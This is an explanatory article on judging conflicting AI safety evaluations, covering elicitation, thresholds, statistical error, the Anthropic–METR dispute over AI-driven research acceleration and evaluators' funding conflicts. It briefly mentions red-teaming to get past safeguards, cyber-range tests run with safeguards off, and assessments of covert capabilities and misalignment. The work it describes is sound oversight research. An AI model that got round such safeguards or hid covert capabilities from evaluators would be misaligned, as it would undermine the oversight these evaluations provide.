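# How to weigh conflicting AI safety evaluations by funder, track record and incentive

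## What AI evaluations are, who produces them and why they disagree

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of the risks of its own models, including the risk that AI was speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, disagreed in November after about eleven weeks with the company's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the public assessment "overall understates" the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

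Each of these documents is an evaluation, meaning a test or structured review of what an AI system can do or how likely it is to cause harm. Anyone who publishes one is an evaluator, including the company that built the system. Governments want to rely more on such work, and California and dozens of countries are seeking mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). When two evaluations of one system disagree, the evaluators' financial stakes alone are a poor basis for a single judgement. An evaluator with nothing to gain can still use a weak method or have bad luck, and a company with billions at stake can still be right about its own model.

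### Capability, safety and elicitation

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do. It is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that the evaluator marks in the same way for every model. In one longer task, a "capture the flag" exercise, the model gets software tools and has to find text hidden in a target computer. A safety evaluation estimates how likely the system is to cause harm. That likelihood depends on what the system can do, how well its safeguards hold, how the model behaves when nobody is directing it, and who is using it.

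CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses biology to illustrate the gap between test results and real-world risk. An evaluator can test whether a chatbot correctly answers questions about dangerous viruses, but those answers may not help anyone make a weapon, since the same information may be available through a web search. To find out, evaluators run uplift studies, which compare how people do at a task with and without the model. They also use red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards. Because evaluators don't carry out real biological attacks, even these studies measure the risk indirectly, for example by timing how long a volunteer takes to write a plan.

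Other safety evaluations are written arguments. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues from a series of numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR has published reviews of whether the report's evidence supports its conclusions.

A model's score also depends on who tests it and how much effort they put into getting its best performance, which is called elicitation. The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the main methods: rewording the prompts, adjusting settings such as how predictable the model's output is, giving it extra training on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards, and building software around it so that it can use the internet or query itself repeatedly. An evaluator who does too little of this will make a model look weaker than it would be in the hands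 of a determined user. Writing about its first year of work, the institute thought its tests were still far from drawing out a model's best performance. An evaluator who tunes the prompts on the same tasks that later count towards the score will overstate what the model can do, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks apart.

### How a result becomes a decision

Evaluation results mostly affect decisions through thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a rule or a company's policy requires action. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, staff at AI companies usually start by testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

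Anthropic has a threshold of this kind for AI that speeds up AI research, and the autumn dispute was over whether the company had crossed it. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when its overall progress in capabilities reaches, or looks set to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", as quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

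For most purposes the gap between 1.9 and 2.1 would be too small to argue about, but with a threshold at 2, it decides whether a rule applies. The two sides can agree about the danger and still disagree about the rule, which is roughly what happened here. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's report includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research, so the company both revised the threshold and measured its own distance from it. The AI Security Institute wants evaluators to define in advance which test results would count as above a threshold, which would at least stop anyone from moving the threshold after seeing the score.

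### Who evaluates, and what they depend on

AI companies evaluate their own models, as Anthropic did in August. They have fuller access to the models than anyone else, but they depend on investment and on sales of the products they are evaluating.

Some evaluators are paid contractors, such as Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking skills for AI developers. These contractors get both their income and their access to the model from its developer.

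Nonprofit evaluators such as METR rely on donations. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept access to models and tokens, the units companies use to measure use of their models. METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, shows how much that access matters. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to try the model itself. METR also gave Anthropic the chance to review and edit the summary before signing off on it.

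Universities mostly access models through the same interface as paying customers, and they fund their evaluations with grants and gifts, some from AI companies. One example is Stanford University's HELM project, which runs the same public tests on many companies' models.

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, spend public money and rely on companies to give them access to models before release. They also have political superiors. In the United States, officials recently asked staff of the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

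Advocacy groups depend on donors who share their aims, and usually work from public documents and whatever companies choose to tell them. For example, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades AI companies.

Some outside organisations now also supply embedded evaluators, who get access inside an AI company similar to an employee's, though how similar is disputed. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would take in staff from four organisations. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers complained to NPR that the access fell well short of what the company had promised. Staff from Apollo Research, for example, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not already approved.

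Evaluators can therefore lose more than money. A company that cannot cut a nonprofit's pay can still withdraw its access or redact its evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed one outside review but made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the study of research speed, however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Convictions are another kind of stake. Critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good in which many people treat AI catastrophe as a priority, as Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026).

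### Why results differ

Two evaluators can disagree because they measured different things, because of chance, or because at least one of them is biased. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and it is easy to accuse an evaluator of bias too early.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got conflicting results when it looked for a recent acceleration in AI capabilities. It found one on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and none on a fourth. Epoch AI produced all four results, so a conflict of interest doesn't explain the difference. Its researchers point out that on one measure the models had no access to external tools, a set-up that companies have not focused on in recent training, so slower progress there may be real. They also had only about a year of earlier data for a test called WeirdML V2, too little to detect a change of pace with any confidence,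 so that part of the disagreement may be chance.

Evaluations that share a label can measure different things. The Frontier Model Forum notes that no technical standards exist for these evaluations, and that evaluators who repeat a test often find that the model is surprisingly sensitive to small changes in the prompt or that the scoring method biased the results.

Evaluations can disagree by chance because models do not give the same answer every time and studies with human participants tend to be small. CSET cites an uplift study on planning a biological attack in which participants' expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model. In a study like that, a couple of extra experts in one group could make the model appear to have an effect it doesn't have, or hide a real one.

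Bias is a consistent lean in one direction, and it need not involve money or dishonesty. An evaluator whose elicitation is always weak will always report capabilities too low, whoever funds it. A conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could lead an evaluator to prefer one result, is a reason to look for bias but doesn't prove it. Chance and bias can both affect the same piece of evidence. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model. In its review of that report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, which is a problem of chance, and to the framing of the questions, which could push every answer the same way. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

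Averaging more results reduces random error but not a lean that all the evaluators share. Suppose a model's true success rate on some set of tasks is 40%, and each evaluator's result has a random error with a typical size (standard deviation) of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel in an average. Now suppose that every evaluator also leans 8 points low, perhaps because they all use the same weak prompts. For an average of *n* results with random error *s* and common lean *b*, the typical error is √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*), in which only the *s*²/*n* term shrinks as *n* grows.

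| Results averaged | Typical error with no lean (points) | Typical error when all lean 8 points low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 8.1 |

Going from 25 results to 100 halves the error in the middle column but barely changes it in the last. Worse, the biased average looks trustworthy. Twenty-five results would centre on about 32%, with a margin of about 2 points, judging by their scatter. The true figure of 40% is four margins away, so a reader who had only those results would confidently rule it out.

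Weight is the share that one result gets in a combined estimate, and the shares add up to 1. Results of 30% and 50% average to 40% with equal weights, and to 35% if the lower one gets a weight of 0.75. It is right to give a noisy result less weight, but a bias of known size should be corrected instead. If an evaluator's results are reliably 8 points too low, it makes sense to add 8 points and keep the result, which may then be among the best available.

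### What other fields offer, and what is missing

Election polling has the most developed methods for this correction. Many firms measure the same thing in the same week, so statisticians can estimate each firm's house effect, the amount by which its results consistently run above or below the others', and subtract it. Researchers who study industry funding, mostly in medicine, estimate the funding effect, which is the average difference between the results of studies that an interested company paid for and those of similar studies that it did not. Forecast scoring provides a way to grade a track record. Forecasters state probabilities, and once the outcomes are known, a scoring rule gives better scores to those whose probabilities came closest.

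Scoring polls and forecasts requires known outcomes, such as election results. AI safety often lacks these, since many claims about catastrophic risk are never settled by events.

Suppose one evaluator puts the chance that a model causes a catastrophe within a year at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and no catastrophe happens. The first evaluator gave that outcome a probability of 99% and the second gave it 90%, so it favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99/0.90). Ten years without a catastrophe would raise the factor to about 2.6, but only if the risk stayed the same throughout, and companies replace their models much sooner than that. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the higher estimate by a factor of 10. If a company responds to a warning by adding safeguards, a year without a catastrophe afterwards is not evidence that the warning was wrong.

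Claims about capability are settled more often, though seldom cleanly. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that its models carried very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. When METR reviewed the report, it thought the evidence inadequate and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. But by then METR had tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the report, and nobody had publicly reported that it could automate research in any key field. METR agreed with the conclusion because of this later evidence. Someone who scored only the outcome would credit Anthropic with a correct call and miss that the company had reached it on weak evidence.

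## Checking whether two evaluations really conflict

Two evaluators can report different results and both be right, so it helps to check for this before deciding which one to believe. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. When o3 went on sale in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. The two organisations had run different tests, so both figures could be accurate. OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model, had let it use a lot of computing on each problem, and had probably used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a newer set of 290. The remaining complaint was about presentation, since customers could never buy the version that scored more than 25%.

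Seven checks catch most false conflicts:

1. Did both evaluators test the same version of the model, at about the same date?
2. Did they measure the same quantity?
3. Did they put similar effort into elicitation?
4. Did they test with the model's safeguards on or off?
5. Did they score the results in the same way?
6. Did they compare the results with the same threshold?
7. Is the gap larger than the uncertainty in the two results?

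Doing them in this order saves work. There is no point in comparing the margins of error of two numbers that measure different things.

### Version, date and quantity

Two evaluations that name the same model may have tested different versions, because companies change models between preview and release. Companies also keep some models for internal use, so anyone who tracks only the public models can get a different rate of progress from someone who sees them all. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a "Model 2" that Anthropic uses only internally and rates as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that adding newer internal models raised one estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times the old pace to about 1.9 times.

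A document's date can also mislead. Anthropic's August risk report describes the situation on 15 July, so a reader who compares it with a test from late August is comparing models about six weeks apart.

Differences in the quantity measured are harder to spot, because evaluators use the same words for different things. For example, three figures for how much faster Anthropic now works can all be true because they measure different things. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In informal emoji polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR put the company's overall progress at about twice its earlier pace.

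Cotra explains how a large speed-up for researchers can become a much smaller one for the company. A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it and on software improvements that get more out of that computing. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress, and computing keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, software has to improve three times as fast (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Improving software takes computing to test ideas as well as researchers' labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by four to nine times, the square of two to three. Cotra ends up at roughly ten, arguing that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

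That is close to the staff's own figure of 12, but I would not give the match much weight. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and a model with this many adjustable assumptions could have matched a wide range of answers.

The code figure also has to be converted into researchers' effective output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code implies that this output has more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. This is a personal view that some colleagues reject. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about "speed", the difference in how long tasks take, and "value", what a person's team or managers would find worthwhile. Speed can overstate value when people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped.

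Claims of acceleration also need a baseline. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace against a single trend fitted to data from 2023 onwards, and linked the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which first appeared in late 2024. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's baseline may therefore already include much of the speed-up Epoch AI found. If one of them found an acceleration and the other did not, that alone would not be a conflict.

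### Elicitation, safeguards and scoring

When two evaluations use different elicitation, the right figure depends on what the reader wants to know. A success shows that the model can do the task, unless it cheated or saw the answers in training, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation. The higher of two sound results is usually the relevant one for someone worried about what a determined user could extract from a model, while the result from ordinary settings matters more to someone deciding whether to buy the product.

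Safeguards can produce even larger gaps. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute disclosed that it had tested with the safeguards off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error had given the models extra starting access. If another tester found that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused to attack a network, both results could be correct. The institute's test is evidence of what the models could do for someone who has got round the safeguards and is attacking an undefended network. It is much weaker evidence of what they could do for an ordinary subscriber, or against a company whose security team would notice the intrusion.

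Some conditions made the task more difficult. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat one of the institute's test networks, but that network was small and weakly defended. "An AI model beat the institute's cyber test" was true both times, but the achievements were quite different.

The phrase "every completed run" reflects a scoring choice. If some runs did not finish, an evaluator who counted those as failures would report a lower success rate from the same data. Similar choices can have a large effect on METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates that human time by averaging only the successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's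 time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A ten-hour horizon would become roughly 13 to 15 hours with no change in the model's behavior.

The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. Two people could therefore disagree about how long a task today's models can handle and still agree about how fast that length is growing.

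### Thresholds and uncertainty

Evaluators who agree on a measurement can still reach opposite verdicts because they use different thresholds. A company can also change its thresholds between reports. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's definitions of its thresholds had become more detailed by August, and that for new biological weapons the definition had narrowed to models that substitute for scarce human expertise. "Below the threshold" may therefore mean something different in August than it did in February. Verbal ratings are worse because, as Mowshowitz also points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" risk have no strict definitions. If one evaluator writes "low" and another "very low", they may have the same probability in mind, and the simplest remedy is to ask each for a number.

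The last check is whether chance could explain the gap. If the errors are independent and the 95% margins are *m*₁ and *m*₂, the margin on the gap is √(*m*₁² + *m*₂²). Suppose one evaluator reports a success rate of 40% and another 52%, each give or take 8 points. The margin on the gap is √(8² + 8²), or 11.3 points. The gap is 12 points, just above the margin, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Many readers only check whether the two ranges overlap, and they would miss this difference because the ranges overlap between 44% and 48%. For o3 on FrontierMath, the gap was about 15 points and the margin about 7, so the two tests must have differed in some way, which the earlier checks identify.

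Published margins of error rarely cover every source of error. ErnestScribbler found that METR's margins on time horizons widen by 14% when they include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in those times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The most capable models are also hard to measure because few tasks are long enough to test them. The Decoder reported that when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, only five of its 228 tasks were rated at 16 hours or longer, and METR declined to give precise estimates above that level. If two evaluators had used those tasks and reported 20 and 40 hours, it would have been hard to say that they disagreed.

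### The dispute over Anthropic's speed

The autumn dispute between Anthropic and METR is harder to resolve than the one over o3. Brinsa reports the contents of Anthropic's private version, which METR could read, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's figures. Each number below is a multiple of a slower pace.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it describes |
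|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Anthropic's public report | Speed-up from AI, as of 15 July |
| Just below 2 | Anthropic's private version | The same, with more doubt |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from the private version | One of Anthropic's leading indicators |
| About 2 | METR's overall judgement | Total acceleration, as of October |
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main benchmark analysis | Growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025 |
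| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same analysis under other assumptions | As above |
| 1.4 | The same analysis with all developers' models | A wider set of models |

The dates differ by about three months. If AI's contribution was growing, a company slightly below 2 in July could easily have reached 2 by October. But the dates don't fully explain the conflict, because METR also reviewed Anthropic's position as of July and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

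Anthropic and METR were also describing different quantities. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI. METR compared the company's pace with its own past, whatever the cause, and then guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. METR's figure can be converted to Anthropic's measure. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI's speed-up is then 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, which is below 2, as Anthropic said. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the total acceleration was 1.3, and about 2.1 if it was 3. These conversions are rough because METR regards the 80% as very uncertain, but they show that "not yet by a factor of 2" and "about twice as fast" are compatible.

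The conflict would return if Anthropic meant only the speed of its researchers' own work. Under Cotra's model, doubling that speed would raise the pace of overall progress to about 1.2 or 1.3 times what it was, well short of METR's estimate. But in the private version, Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and "overall" suggests the broader meaning.

Elicitation and safeguards explain little here, because METR worked from Anthropic's own records and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Scoring matters more. METR's benchmark analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Such a scale has no natural unit, so the analyst must assume how difficulty is spread across the tasks, and an assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster.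 Changing this assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

The two estimates do not conflict once uncertainty is taken into account. Anthropic's private estimate of just below 2 is well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. If the interval is read as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. METR's overall judgement also used other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgement. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish,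 the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The two organisations hold similar views of the facts but differ over how to describe a number this close to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and I think METR was right. Anthropic did say in August that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported, but the public wording was still firmer than the private version supported.

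Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depends on three points that better measurement alone would not settle.

The first difference is the baseline. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which it acknowledges may have been an unusually slow period. If the fastest earlier pace was 10% higher than that average, METR's figure of 2 falls to about 1.8.

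Readers could also disagree about how much of the doubling AI must cause. Cotra summarises the policy as requiring only that AI be a plausible cause, and METR's central estimates would meet that condition. In the August report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes a doubling "attributable to automation of AI R&D". A strict reader could take this to mean that AI must account for the whole doubling, and a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI would then be too small.

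Finally, someone has to decide which capabilities count, because the policy concerns overall progress but METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well findings from tasks with clear answers apply to more complex work.

Since August, Anthropic has moved close to Cotra's view that the company has already crossed the threshold. In its stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and under the policy an expected doubling counts too. Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences than the word may suggest. Anthropic describes the doubling as a potential early warning, not a sign that the danger has already arrived.

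### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its support

In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR accepted that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. A simple record of who agrees with whom would miss that second finding. METR criticised the staff survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It recommended a larger sample, finer options and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. METR also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. Even a perfect survey would not have fixed this gap in the argument, and by the autumn the two organisations were disputing acceleration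 short of full automation.

METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original review. That version is useful to anyone keeping records because a company's first version of a report is better evidence of how it argues before anyone has corrected it, though the company deserves credit for improving the report after criticism.

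The likelihood of a conclusion and the strength of the evidence offered for it should be recorded separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is initially 70% confident that a company's model cannot automate research. The company runs a weak survey, whose results are only 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and the reader's confidence rises to 74%. An outside evaluator later runs tests whose results are five times as likely if the claim is true, and confidence rises to 93%. The company's conclusion now looks very probable, but its survey contributed almost nothing, since confidence would have reached 92% without it.

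This matters most for the next model. If the company repeats the survey on a stronger system that nobody outside has tested yet, a reader who remembers only that the last conclusion held up will trust the new one too much. The survey alone would justify at most 74% confidence in the new conclusion, and probably less, since a stronger model would justify starting below 70%.

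## Recording what each evaluator stands to gain or lose

When two evaluations conflict, the next step is to record what each evaluator stands to gain or lose from its result. Discarding every source with a stake would leave hardly any sources. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the documents companies publish about new models. The companies had done 68% of these evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in the rest, and developers had funded some of the evaluators they relied on.

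The record below covers eight kinds of stake. It should describe one evaluator and one claim at a time.

| Stake | What to write down | Result it usually favours |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Who pays, what share of the evaluator's income this is, and whether the fee depends on the findings | Whatever the payer wants |
| Donors | The largest donors, their share of income, and what they own | Results that suit the donors' investments or convictions |
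| Equity | Shares in the company or its rivals that the evaluator, its staff or their families hold | Good news about companies they own, bad news about rivals |
| Future access | Who can end the evaluator's access to models and data, and how quickly | Results the company can live with |
| Job prospects | Recent jobs, consulting work and job talks | Results that please a likely employer |
| Personal ties | Partners, relatives, friends and shared offices | Results that don't embarrass them |
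| Mission | What the evaluator has campaigned for or predicted | Results that prove it right |
| National rivalry | Which government pays or supervises the evaluator | Results that help that country's companies or policies |

For a particular claim, the last column should contain "higher", "lower" or "unclear". It helps to fill it in before looking at the result, since almost any result can be explained by some motive afterwards. "Not known" is a different entry from "none". An evaluator that publishes its donors will have a longer record than one that keeps them secret, so a reader who only counts entries will penalize the more open evaluator.

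### The direction depends on the claim

AI companies want to look capable to customers and harmless to regulators. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it benefits from reporting that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day. It has also said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, which suits it because that doubling is one of its thresholds. Both claims may be true, but a reader who had noted only that Anthropic tends to exaggerate, or only that it tends to play things down, would have misjudged the incentive behind one of them.

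Contractors have mixed incentives too. They want the company to hire them again, which favours mild findings, but a security firm that also sells repairs gains from finding faults.

Advocacy groups and safety nonprofits may gain from alarming results, which bring attention, donations and a larger role in regulation. But a nonprofit that relies on a company for access also has a reason to judge that company gently. For METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, the record would list "higher" under mission, because METR exists to warn about such things, and "lower" under future access, because Anthropic's public figure was below 2. If some of METR's donors own AI shares, that might add another "higher", because investors like fast progress. Having two entries for "higher" and one for "lower" would mean very little, because nobody knows how strong each influence is.

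### What evaluators disclose about their money

The most useful disclosures give percentages. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, got 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took nothing directly from AI developers and had done no paid evaluations by early November 2026. Transluce owns no shares in AI developers and bars staff from evaluating a company in which they, their spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest.

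OpenAI named Transluce as one of its embedded evaluators that November. The record for that work should include both percentages, because 6% came from people at the company under evaluation and 32% from people at a major rival. It is unclear which way either share might bias the evaluation, since employees who donate to an evaluator may well want it to be tough on their employer. Both percentages could also be too low, because Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for the company when they gave. Its figures would leave out a gift from someone who had left a month earlier and still held a fortune in shares.

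METR does not accept donations from employees of leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. In an earlier fundraising note, METR's founder, Barnes, was open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR can now afford to be stricter because it secured about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Its donors include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which is also an evaluator.

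Dates and amounts make a donor list much easier to use. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists individual donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI learned the value of prompt disclosure from its own delay. OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to a large share of its problems and solutions, but Epoch AI made the funding public only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch AI later published a lower score for o3, which is some evidence that the money had not bought a favourable result.

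The evaluators Anthropic took on in autumn 2026 have different financial arrangements. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. METR accepts no fee, but Anthropic gave METR's six-person team equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with several others.

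Under Anthropic's stated criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so it does not depend on one client's evaluation fee, though the fee may matter a great deal to the team doing the work. Accenture probably has more at stake in its other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude to large organisations, and a damning evaluation of Claude would be awkward for the people selling it.

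### AEF-1 and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Under the standard, the company being evaluated must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts for each evaluation. A checklist covers specific cases, such as staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor.

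AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) rules out evaluators that are owned or governed by AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept rewards that depend on the findings. It allows ordinary fees, so Accenture's fee would be acceptable if it did not depend on the result, but Accenture's other business with Anthropic looks hard to reconcile with the letter. The conditions also include protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues when the findings are unflattering.

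Some of the people who helped write or endorsed these rules have a stake in them. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to AEF-1, and the letter's signatories include leaders and staff of several evaluators that would get more work if companies followed its advice. But the rules also bind those evaluators, and SecureBio, for example, says it follows AEF-1.

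The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objects mainly that the standard's checklist leaves out too much. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he compares the standard with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and science and says it largely ignores them.

The checklist covers only whether staff work for the company during the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left or are about to join. The journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. According to Bak-Coleman, METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed disclosed that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist answer was still "No". He also points to a METR employee who had recently left OpenAI and was credited on a report evaluating it, though the report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job. In a third case, a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote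 a Transluce evaluation of one of its models.

Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and in November 2026 OpenAI took on Goodfire as an embedded evaluator. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations let a panel member with ties to a competitor discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

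Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies, has no specific question that would catch shares given to a sister, and cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about its future access. A few more questions would easily close the first two gaps and the one on recent jobs. Worry about access is harder to address, because it exists whenever a company can choose its evaluators, even if everyone fills in the form honestly.

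In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traces how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, how those charities support evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if BP and Shell were the companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors. METR's conflict policy includes a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of every conflict. Bak-Coleman suggests that many outsiders would trust it less.

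The network shows that influence is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a result. Bak-Coleman says he is partly concerned with how independent the evaluators appear. He also calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims", so his record needs an entry under mission too.

### Is METR too friendly or too alarmist?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place in banks, and gave METR as an example. The blogger SE Gyges rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot throw them out, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access.

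SE Gyges also describes personal and financial ties. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The free tokens that METR accepts could be worth millions of dollars. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. SE Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the RAND money to reach METR, but admits this can't be proved.

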